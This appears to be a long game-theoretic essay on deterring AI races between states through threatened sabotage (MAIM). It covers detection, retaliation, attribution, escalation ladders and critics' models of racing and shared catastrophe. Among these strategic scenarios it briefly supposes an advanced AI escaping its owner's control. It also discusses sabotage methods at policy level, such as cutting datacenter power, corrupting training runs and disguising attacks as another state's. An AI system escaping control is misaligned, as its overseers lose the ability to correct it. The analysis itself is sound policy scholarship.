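Each state does better by hardening its AI project against sabotage, whatever the other does, but if both harden, both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual vulnerability can last only if each state can see the other hardening and respond before the work is finished.

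The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile defense. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles would have had less to fear from retaliation, and its rival would have felt pressure to build more missiles or strike early. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two countries agreed to strict limits on these defenses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the treaty as an example of efforts to keep nuclear deterrence stable, and suggests an international ban on datacenters in bunkers or on submarines.

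A ban on bunkers could work in much the same way, because excavation is slow and hard to disguise. A ban on better cybersecurity would be harder to enforce. A company can fix software flaws in days without anyone outside noticing, and it has good reasons to do so that are unrelated to a race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also raises the possibility that each side could run out of ways to sabotage the other as its rival repairs the weaknesses they exploited. Even the treaty limiting missile defenses, which had no comparable everyday use, ended after the United States withdrew in 2002.

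The United States might also refuse to remain vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which it hardens its projects, conceals their progress and commits itself to massive retaliation against any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. The paper's defender in the comments calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", since it could protect a datacenter without any physical defenses, and considers it plausible but destabilizing.

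### When better security weakens deterrence

MAIM needs security at AI laboratories to be strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let in rival governments. That level of security may not exist, because a criminal group with good AI tools may be able to find the same flaws as a government's hackers.

Improving security could also make conflict more likely before it makes it less likely. With d at 0.8, C at 100, K at 30 and L at 100, the game has three outcomes, depending on how often sabotage works:

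- If s is at least 0.625, the builder holds back.
- If s is between 0.30 and 0.625, the builder races and the rival attacks any race it detects.
- If s is below 0.30, the builder races and the rival leaves it alone.

A laboratory that steadily improved its defenses would move down this list. Halfway down, its government would feel safe enough to race, while the rival would still see enough chance of success to attack. Security so strong that nobody tried sabotage would avoid that conflict, but only by removing the threat that deters the government from racing.

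The third outcome also assumes that the rival would not turn to missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that very good cybersecurity could lead to such strikes. They add that this could happen even if some states could still break in, because a country without the skills to do so might see few other ways to protect itself. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly predict that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their rivals' best models. Critics and defenders of MAIM therefore agree that perfectly secure laboratories could be dangerous, but they disagree about whether governments can be persuaded to accept weaker security.

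Protecting models more strongly than the datacenters that run them could reduce the conflict. A thief has to copy a model and get it out of the building, whereas a saboteur may only have to cut the power, a method of attack that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists. A company could guard its model files closely but keep its datacenter above ground, in a remote place, with exposed power lines. Terrorists would find the model hard to steal, but a rival government could still halt the work. However, the same protection would keep out spies, so the rival would need inspections to know when to act. An attack on power lines would also be harder to disguise as an accident than a fault deliberately introduced into a training run.

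## How large may the first mover's gain be?

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on how much the winner would gain and how much the loser would lose. Both figures were 100 in most of the earlier examples. MAIM can fail if these stakes are too low, because the rival won't bother to sabotage a race, or too high, because the builder will race despite the risk of sabotage.

### The stakes that deterrence can withstand

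Suppose that victory is worth as much to the builder as it costs the rival, and call this amount the stakes. The earlier conditions for a credible threat and for a builder that holds back then become a lower and an upper limit on the stakes:

**K/s ≤ stakes ≤ C × q/(1 − q)**

With K at 30, s at 0.7, q at 0.56 and C at 100, deterrence holds only for stakes between about 43 and 127. Outside that range the builder races, and the rival sabotages whatever it detects if the stakes are above 127 but leaves the builder alone if they are below 43. At stakes of 200, for example, the builder gains 32 on average from a race and the rival loses 112.

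If C is 10, the upper limit falls to about 13 while the lower one stays at 43, so no stakes satisfy both conditions. C has to reach about 34 before deterrence can work at all. Better spying and sabotage widen the range considerably:

| Builder's loss from a failed race (C) | d = 0.8, s = 0.7 | d = 0.9, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 33 to 43 |
| 50 | 43 to 64 | 33 to 213 |
| 100 | 43 to 127 | 33 to 426 |

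The stakes will probably change as AI improves. A standoff could begin when governments first see AI as worth fighting over, last for some years, and then fail because the prize had grown, even if spying and sabotage worked as well as before. This is awkward for Hendrycks and his co-authors, because their argument requires rivals to fear a decisive strategic advantage and the builder not to want one too much.

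The rival's loss and the builder's gain don't have to be equal. Deterrence needs the loss to be at least 43 and the gain to be at most 127, so it works best when the rival stands to lose more than the builder stands to gain. The danger of losing control of AI raises the rival's expected loss relative to the builder's expected gain. If both governments see a 20 percent chance of an escape that would leave each of them worse off by 100, deterrence holds for prizes between about 29 and 184.

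### Why a shared catastrophe might not restrain anyone

That last result assumes that if the builder holds back, nobody else would build the dangerous system. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan assumes that someone else would, and concludes that even the prospect of global ruin would not slow a race.

In Tan's model, two states are close to deploying human-level AI, and the game ends when one of them does. The first to deploy pays a fixed cost I. With probability π its system is safe and it wins a prize V. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe and each state loses D. More safety research raises π, but it takes time, and the other state may deploy first. Tan assumes that second place is worth roughly nothing.

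Deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I on average. Waiting while the other state deploys is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and a state does better to deploy whenever:

**V > I/π**

By contrast, D, now the damage from retaliation, does affect the decision to launch a nuclear first strike, as in the earlier comparison with MAD. With π as the chance of disarming the enemy and the fixed cost included, a strike is worthwhile only when:

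**V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π**

If π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000, a nuclear power would strike first only for a prize above 262.5, but a state in the AI race would deploy for any prize above 12.5. If D doubles, the nuclear threshold rises to 512.5 and the AI threshold stays at 12.5.

Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region". A state whose prize lies in this range deploys its system even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, and can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. A state that gave its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe, and its rival's 70 percent, would deploy first even for a prize of zero. Tan also doubts that a smaller disaster would lead the two sides to stop racing, since it would leave the winner's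 prize intact.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on what happens when a state waits. Tan assumes that waiting preserves the peace in the nuclear case, but that the rival deploys anyway in the AI case. If the chance of the rival deploying were only 50 percent, the threshold would be 137.5 instead of 12.5, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

The states in Tan's model also cannot sabotage each other. Suppose that a state which waits can stop its rival 56 percent of the time, and that trying to do so lowers its payoff by 24 on average. Waiting is then worth −112 instead of −200, and the threshold for deploying first rises from 12.5 to about 123. A version of the argument published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects "the comforting delusion that deterrence will save us", but by deterrence it means building more chips and bigger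 models. Tan's result shows that fear of a shared catastrophe may not be enough to deter a race, but not that a threat to stop the other side's project would also fail.

### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also assume that the first mover would gain enormously, but they conclude that rational states should prefer not to race. They grant two assumptions to those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care mainly about survival, not expansion. They argue that if both assumptions were true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

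The first danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it, hoping to keep the fighting limited. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, if it could deceive them about its progress, or if they expected to win the race. Rivals who did not understand superintelligence would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race them. Secrecy would be hard to maintain, and a race that China expected to win would leave no time for caution.

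Another danger is losing control of the system, since one that could defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman think that only extremely fast progress could produce such an advantage, and fast progress would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even a controllable system could endanger democracy, because the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government.

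They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 percent likely to do so. A state has no such reason to hold back in a prisoner's dilemma, such as the earlier one over hardening.

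Their argument still allows for a race between frightened states. They imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement would change this decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

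Katzke and Futerman agree with Tan about what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. A state in the suicide region would also be better off if neither side deployed, so Tan's race would become a trust dilemma if both sides could choose to hold back and trust each other to do so. They disagree about whether states still have that choice. Tan describes a race already underway, in which the other side accelerates by default, while Katzke and Futerman describe states that can still decide not to start one.

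Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on their assumption that states seek only security. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, perhaps because a government wanted to dominate others, their example would become a prisoner's dilemma. The danger to democracy may not restrain leaders either, since those who decide to race might be the ones who gain power at home.

Sabotage could make restraint less dependent on trust. Suppose a state that holds back can stop a lone racer 56 percent of the time and so restore the payoff of 10. Holding back is then worth 5.6 before the cost of sabotage, compared with 1 for joining the race. If sabotage costs less than 4.6 on average, the state does better by holding back even if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman treat attacks mainly as a danger, but they come close to MAIM when they suggest that, once leaders understood the risks, the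 prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

### What the other models add

Several later models allow for both a race and mutual restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two states choose between a normal and an accelerated program. The winner gets A, the loser gets a smaller but positive amount B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A state that keeps to the normal program while the other accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

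**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

If c is larger than the amount on the left, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration is also stable. Suppose A is 100 and x is 0.2. If second place is worth almost nothing, the shared cost c must exceed 30 to make restraint stable. If second place is worth 40, c only needs to exceed 18. Abraham and colleagues also find that cooperation is easier when states earn good returns from ordinary AI along the way and don't expect the decisive breakthrough soon.

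*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, expresses a similar condition as a probability. It calculates that if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent chance of doom is enough to make mutual restraint stable. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a state that stops when the other side has stopped is in no danger of losing and has to weigh only victory against doom. Fear of losing still matters when a state doubts that the other side has stopped.

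*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers states that can pause to make their systems safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out, because a state that pauses may still win, and would then do so safely. In one setting, where the winner takes everything and the states are evenly matched, a state that pauses while its rival races still has about an 18 percent chance of winning.

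For this case, their formulas give three results:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
- If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, these limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A smaller advantage for the winner therefore makes restraint easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding accumulated risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

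| Model | If a state holds back | Second place | Can a shared catastrophe restrain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | The rival deploys | Worth about zero | No |
| Katzke and Futerman | The rival may hold back too | The worst outcome | Yes, with enough trust |
| Abraham and colleagues | The rival may hold back too | Worth something | Yes, if it is costly enough and each trusts the other |
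| Roussel and colleagues | The rival may hold back too | Depends on the winner's advantage | Yes, and even without trust if it is costly enough |

### Would second place be worth nothing?

Giving second place some value changes little in Tan's model. With the earlier numbers, giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises the threshold for deploying from 12.5 to only 25. The loser would have to receive about 49 percent of the prize for both states to wait until the prize outweighed their combined expected losses. In the sabotage game, however, the value of second place helps determine the rival's loss, L, and therefore whether the rival would intervene.

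Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the size of the first mover's gain depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. For example, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If deterrence does not survive, the winner could dictate terms to everyone else.

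They think nuclear forces might resist advanced AI better than many people expect. The weapons are simple, hackers cannot reach them through a network, and seawater limits how well anyone can listen for submarines. Governments that felt threatened could also protect their forces by letting more people order a launch or by building automatic launch systems. These measures would make accidental war more likely, so an attempt to escape nuclear deterrence could endanger the first mover too.

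James Fearon, whose theory of preventive war appears above, makes the fullest case against a decisive advantage in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could test beforehand, so even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or by hiding weapons at sea or inside the attacker's country.

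A perfect missile defense would face similar problems, and an enemy could avoid it by smuggling in a bomb. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Even enormous economic growth might not let the winner of an AI race conquer such a country. He concludes that a sudden, decisive advantage is too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks.

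Fearon's argument is strongest on the conquest of a nuclear state, but a country could lose a great deal without losing its territory. He accepts that better targeting could help China attack Taiwan, and that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's command systems could greatly strengthen ordinary military operations. A surprised government might also not have time to build the countermeasures he describes.

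A simple calculation shows why MAIM suits governments that are worried about a decisive advantage but not convinced of it. Suppose that victory changes each side's position by 300 if it brings a decisive advantage and by 20 if it doesn't. With C at 100, deterrence holds only if both governments put the chance of a decisive advantage between about 8 and 38 percent, though the exact limits depend on these arbitrary payoffs. If the governments accept Fearon's view, they may put the chance below 8 percent, in which case the rival has no reason to sabotage a race. The essay on AI and war cited above puts it above 50 percent, at least for a country that alone has superintelligence. At 50 percent, the builder would race despite the threat.

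### The lead matters more than the level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether a system is decisive depends on how far it is ahead of everyone else's, although both sides of this dispute sometimes speak as if reaching a certain level of ability were enough. A very advanced system might easily overpower a country with today's AI but have no such advantage over a country whose AI was one step behind. In the game, G and L could remain small even as AI became extraordinarily capable, provided that no state got far ahead.

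Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect followers to stay close to the leader. If extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. A follower can also train its model on the answers of a better one (distillation) or steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of security, experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025, while only level five would reliably stop a determined and well-funded state.

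Katzke and Futerman point out that a country that wants to win the AI race faces a dilemma, because its rivals can keep up if they can steal its work and may attack if they cannot. Better security against theft therefore raises the stakes for both sides and can give a rival a new reason for sabotage.

The main reason to expect a large lead is an intelligence recursion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of the respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

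Suppose a builder is six months ahead of its rival when its research becomes ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the builder has made five years of ordinary progress. If the rival's research then speeds up equally, the rival stays six months behind, but that gap now represents progress that used to take five years.

Even so, the rival lacks anything comparable for only those six months. Fearon stresses that even a brilliantly designed weapon needs factories, testing and training before it is useful. Suppose the builder took two years to produce weapons that could disarm its rival. After six months, the rival would reach the stage of research from which the builder started, with 18 months left before the weapons were ready. It might find a countermeasure in that time. An advantage that relied only on software, such as a new form of cyberattack, could take effect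 much sooner.

### The American lead in 2026

The United States had far more computing power than China in 2026, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 suggests that hardware is a poor guide to the gap between the two countries' models. Hardware would matter more in a recursion, because it limits how many AI systems a country can run as researchers. If China stole an American model, it could match American algorithms but would still lack the chips to run as many copies.

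A large lead affects the two countries differently. Suppose the leader in the model of Roussel and colleagues has a 90 percent chance of winning when both sides follow the same policy. With the same winner-take-all settings as before, the leader prefers to pause if the follower does, however mild the possible catastrophe. The follower still prefers to race unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.7 times as bad as victory is good. Racing adds little to the leader's already high chance of winning, but it is the follower's best hope of catching up. If the model is right, a secure American lead would make it easier for the United States to hold back and harder for China to do so.

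Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a leader that can see its rival is years behind. But a visible lead can become dangerous when the leader is about to deploy, because the follower has little left to lose and may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though some Chinese companies had such ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. Rendall and colleagues also quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that Washington expects a larger gain from winning than Beijing does.

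A difference of this kind could undermine deterrence even if one government was right. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, emphasizes that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever it can actually do. Suppose the United States sees a 30 percent chance of a decisive advantage and China sees 5 percent. With the payoffs above, the United States expects to gain 104 from winning and China expects to lose only 34. A credible threat would stop the United States from racing, but China has no reason to make one. If China later raised its estimate to 30 percent, it would have reason to sabotage a project that an earlier threat could have prevented.

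## Would a state carry out the threat?

A rival that had detected a race and could probably stop it would still have to attack a nuclear-armed country to do so. In the sabotage game, attacking reduced the rival's payoff by a fixed amount, K, usually set at 30. A real government could not know its loss in advance, because most of it would depend on how the builder responded.

### Adding retaliation to the game

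Suppose that the builder can either accept the damage from an attack or retaliate, and that retaliation may lead to a general war in which each side loses 1,000. The sabotage itself costs the rival 10, for the agents it exposes and the hacking tools it uses up. Then:

**K = 10 + 1,000 × the chance of war**

The earlier K of 30 corresponds to a 2 percent chance of war. Sabotage saves the rival 70 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of war is 6 percent or less. At 10 percent, K is 110, so the rival does better to let the builder win.

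The 6 percent limit depends on how much worse the rival considers war than defeat. If the rival thought war twice as bad as defeat (L = 500), it would accept a 34 percent chance of war. If it thought war a hundred times as bad, it would accept only 0.6 percent. The builder has to guess how its rival compares the two.

Mazarr says the threat "just isn't credible", partly because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but it matters less for an attack on one project, especially through a computer network.

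### Believable threats are weak

Delaney lists possible attacks on American AI from least to most severe. The list begins with cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables. It then moves to assassinations of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes. It ends with tactical nuclear strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use the methods near the end.

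The early steps are easy to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that slow-moving governments might not develop sabotage methods in time.

The table assigns arbitrary chances of success and of causing a war to three kinds of attack. As before, the rival detects 80 percent of races and the stakes are 100. The builder loses 10 if its project is stopped, in addition to any losses from war.

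| Attack | Stops the project | Leads to war | Rival's gain from attacking | Value of racing if the builder expects the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 0.5% | 15 | 70 |
| Open cyberattack | 50% | 3% | 10 | 32 |
| Missile strike | 90% | 15% | −70 | −99 |

The rival would carry out either of the first two attacks, but the builder would race anyway. The builder would not race if it believed the rival would launch a missile strike, but the rival would lose more by launching one than by letting the race continue.

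Higher stakes can remove this dilemma. If both sides valued the stakes at 200, the rival could begin with an open cyberattack and, if that failed, would gain 20 by firing missiles. A builder that foresaw both steps would expect to lose about 44 by racing. The escalation ladder can therefore work as Hendrycks and his co-authors intend, but only if the rival fears defeat enough to escalate and the builder knows this.

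Delaney notes that the United States might think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" led to little, and suggests that China could show it was serious by escalating gradually. With these numbers, the early steps would not show this, because a rival that would stop at cyberattacks would carry them out just as readily as one prepared to fire missiles. To prove its resolve, the rival would need to take a risk that a less worried government would not. One such risk is a cyberattack with a 5 percent chance of causing a war, which is worthwhile for a government with stakes of 200 but not for one with stakes of 100.

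### Threatening the saboteur

The builder can also try to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney's alternative to MAIM combines three measures that reinforce one another: a promise of massive retaliation, hardening and secrecy. If hardening cut the success rate of sabotage from 70 to 40 percent, the highest chance of war the rival would accept would fall from 6 to 3 percent. If secrecy also left the rival only 60 percent sure that the builder was making a real bid for dominance, that limit would fall to 1.4 percent. The promise of retaliation would then need to be only slightly believable to deter sabotage.

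Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, as evidence that a cyberattack on an American AI project could risk nuclear war. The review said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". According to the Arms Control Association, the 2010 review used the same language, but the 2018 review added that these circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on targets such as civilian infrastructure.

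Officials and outside analysts disagreed about how much this changed. Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018) reports that two of the review's main authors said it did not change when a president might order a nuclear strike. An analysis from NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, called the addition unprecedented.

On either reading, the policy applies more plausibly to some kinds of sabotage than others. A cyberattack that blacked out several states to stop a datacenter could count as a strategic attack on infrastructure. A corrupted training run that killed nobody, and that engineers might mistake for a software fault, would be a very weak reason for nuclear war. The review therefore does most to discourage the attacks whose threat was already hard to believe.

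The promise of retaliation also has a credibility problem. Once sabotage has stopped the project, the builder would lose 1,000 in a war without getting the project back. A builder that considered only its future losses would never start such a war, and a rival that knew this could sabotage the project safely.

Still, a state might have other reasons to respond. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a game-theoretic study of cyberattacks, suggest that retaliation can interrupt an attack in progress, discourage later ones or satisfy a desire for revenge. They cite Israel's 2019 bombing of a building that allegedly housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first direct military response to a cyber threat, but Hamas had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

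The first two reasons mostly support limited retaliation. Suppose a limited response costs the builder 20 and has a 50 percent chance of ending the sabotage and letting the builder win 100. The builder would carry it out. If the response also cost the rival 20, K would be 30. Sabotage would save the rival only 35 on average, because the builder would recover half the time, but that is still more than K, so the rival would attack. The builder faces the same dilemma as the rival, because the retaliation it would willingly carry out is too weak to deter and a threat of stronger retaliation is hard to believe.

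The desire for revenge is less predictable. Wildeford and Delaney note that American politicians might portray any concession to a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail. A rival could reasonably dismiss the official promise of massive retaliation and still fear a 6 percent chance that anger or confusion would lead to war.

### The norm against bombing datacenters

Governments treat training AI models as a normal, legitimate activity and would regard a missile strike on a datacenter as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM could work only if states came to see the largest training runs or datacenters as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

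The comparison with MAD shows that such norms can change, but governments accepted MAD after they had seen what nuclear weapons could do. Under MAIM, they would have to accept attacks on civilian projects before anyone had built the system they feared.

The present norm is also weaker for some attacks than for others. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, and that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. In the game, breaking a norm adds to K. If the rival's lost trade and alliances add 30, the highest chance of war it would accept falls from 6 to 3 percent. A change in norms could remove that penalty, but the danger of retaliation would remain.

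### The pressure to strike first

In a critique for AI Frontiers, Arnold warns of a spiral in which each government wants to attack first because it expects the other to do so. The strength of this pressure depends on how much protection a first strike gives. Suppose a government loses 100 if it is attacked and 30 if it strikes first, but striking first makes an attack 70 percent less likely. It should strike if it sees more than a 43 percent chance that the other side will attack. If striking first makes an attack only 35 percent less likely, the threshold rises to 86 percent. If the reduction is less than 30 percent, a first strike is not worthwhile even against a rival that is certain to attack.

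A nuclear first strike can protect a country by destroying the weapons aimed at it. Wrecking a datacenter would not normally disable the other side's missiles or military hackers, so it might give little protection. This makes Arnold's spiral less likely than its nuclear equivalent, unless the datacenter also runs the systems that would carry out the attack. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is closely tied to military power, and that the victim could see an attack on it as more aggressive than the attacker intended.

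MAIM creates a clearer incentive to strike early, even against a builder with no plans to attack, because a rival that waits may find that the builder has hardened or finished its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned in their 2025 critique that nobody would know when the critical moment had arrived. They expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing what they called, in a passage Mazarr quotes, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

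### Coercion or self-defense?

Rehman and his co-authors also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defense with aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and a rival that sabotages its project is trying to preserve a balance of power.

The threat is coercive, as all deterrence is, so the dispute is about whether the coercion is justified. Sabotage is easiest to justify as self-defense when a project is plainly a bid for dominance and close to success, and much harder to justify when the target is a datacenter that might one day train a dangerous system. The saboteur's own conduct matters too. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, but might accept a slowdown that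 bound both countries.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that premature attacks are a danger of the race itself. One way to test this is to imagine a race in which no government had planned or announced sabotage. Governments would still spy on one another, and a frightened one might still attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the dangers of racing. They think both a race and a policy of deterrence would raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but they cannot say which would raise it more.

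But a doctrine of sabotage would change how governments behaved. A rival with prepared plans would attack more often, and might act on doubtful evidence to show that its threats were serious. However, fewer builders might race, and an attack might be less likely to start a war if both sides understood it. The table compares these effects, again with arbitrary numbers. In every case, an attack has a 70 percent chance of stopping its target.

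| | No doctrine | Doctrine that deters | Doctrine that mostly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder races | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Rival attacks a real race | 20% | 76% | 76% |
| Rival attacks an innocent project | 2% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| An attack leads to war | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Overall chance of war** | **2.6%** | **1.6%** | **4.3%** |
| **Overall chance of a successful bid** | **52%** | **5%** | **23%** |

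Here the doctrine makes war less likely only if it reduces the chance of a race from 60 percent to below about 24 percent, even though each attack is only half as likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that the race creates the danger, but a sabotage doctrine can add to it. This weakens their argument that MAIM would be useful even against a state that kept racing. In the table, a doctrine that mostly fails still more than halves the chance of a successful bid, so a government that feared domination more than war might accept a higher risk of war in exchange.

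### When nobody knows who did it

A threat to retaliate against sabotage requires attribution, although MAIM itself does not. Suppose the builder's response would lead to war 10 percent of the time if the builder knew who had attacked, and this risk is enough to deter the rival. If the builder could identify the attacker only half the time, the chance of war would fall to 5 percent and sabotage would be worthwhile for the rival again.

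Baliga and colleagues model a case in which several states could be suspected of an attack. One of them gets a chance to strike a defender, which then sees an unreliable signal of whether an attack occurred and who was responsible. The defender benefits from punishing the guilty state but loses from punishing an innocent one. It may miss an attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong state.

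All of these mistakes have happened. In 1998, American investigators first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people.

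When one attacker in the model becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less retaliation for each attack, so they become more aggressive too. Suppose China and Russia sabotage American projects equally often and leave similar evidence. If Russia began attacking three times as often as China, the chance that China was behind any particular attack would fall from 50 to 25 percent, which might be too low for the United States to retaliate against China.

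An attacker can also imitate another state. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a natural suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are more likely to mimic states that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to recognize. Under MAIM, states are supposed to explain their escalation ladders openly, but a government that did so would become the obvious suspect whenever an AI project failed, which would give other attackers a reason to imitate it.

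Better evidence about who attacked can weaken deterrence. Suppose that the United States will retaliate only if it is at least 60 percent sure who attacked, and that its evidence always makes it 70 percent sure. It responds to every attack. A new method then makes it 95 percent sure in half of all cases and 45 percent sure in the other half. It is better informed, but it now responds only half the time, and a guilty state escapes retaliation for about a third of its attacks. Baliga and colleagues show that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence in this way, whereas reducing false alarms strengthens it.

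Their results give mixed support to threatening massive retaliation. In the model, having a more destructive way to retaliate always helps the defender. But they assume that retaliation would be credible if the defender knew who was guilty, and their game ends before the attacker can respond. They also find that a state that can commit in advance should sometimes retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that a heavy response to every cyberattack could hit the wrong country and escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

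### Saboteurs with little AI to lose

More rivals could make a race less likely to succeed. If each independently has a 56 percent chance of detecting and stopping it, two would stop it 81 percent of the time and three 91 percent. Three would be just enough to deter a builder that loses only 10 when its project fails.

However, each rival would prefer that another took the risk. Suppose two rivals have detected a race, and each loses K = 60 if it attacks. Either would attack if it were alone, and would stop the project 70 percent of the time, but an attack by one makes an attack by the other less valuable. If they cannot coordinate, each attacks only about 20 percent of the time in equilibrium, and together they stop the project just 27 percent of the time. When K is 30, the problem nearly disappears. Each attacks about 82 percent of the time, and their combined chance of success is also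 about 82 percent. Having more rivals therefore helps deterrence when K is low, but can badly weaken it when K is high.

Some rivals also have less to fear from retaliation. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive in cyberspace than the United States because it has no comparable technology sector to protect. Russia would be in a similar position under MAIM. Suppose the United States responded to sabotage by attacking the saboteur's own AI projects, and China lost 40 from such an attack but Russia lost only 5. China would accept at most a 2 percent chance of war, while Russia would accept up to 5.5 percent.

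To deter Russia, the United States would have to threaten something other than Russia's AI, such as its economy or armed forces, which would carry a greater risk of escalation. An understanding between the United States and China about acceptable AI research would not bind Russia. Russia could also make its sabotage look Chinese, and the United States might then retaliate against China even though China had kept to the agreement.

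## What does a state get for holding back?

A threat deters only if giving in is safer than defying it. If China kept to an agreement and the United States retaliated anyway, China would have gained nothing by its restraint. In the sabotage game, holding back was worth zero to the builder, assuming that nobody would attack or dominate a state that did not race. The margin for error is small. With C at 100, a race is worth −12, and if the rival is also racing, deterrence fails once the builder believes there is more than a 27 percent chance that its restraint would let the rival win.

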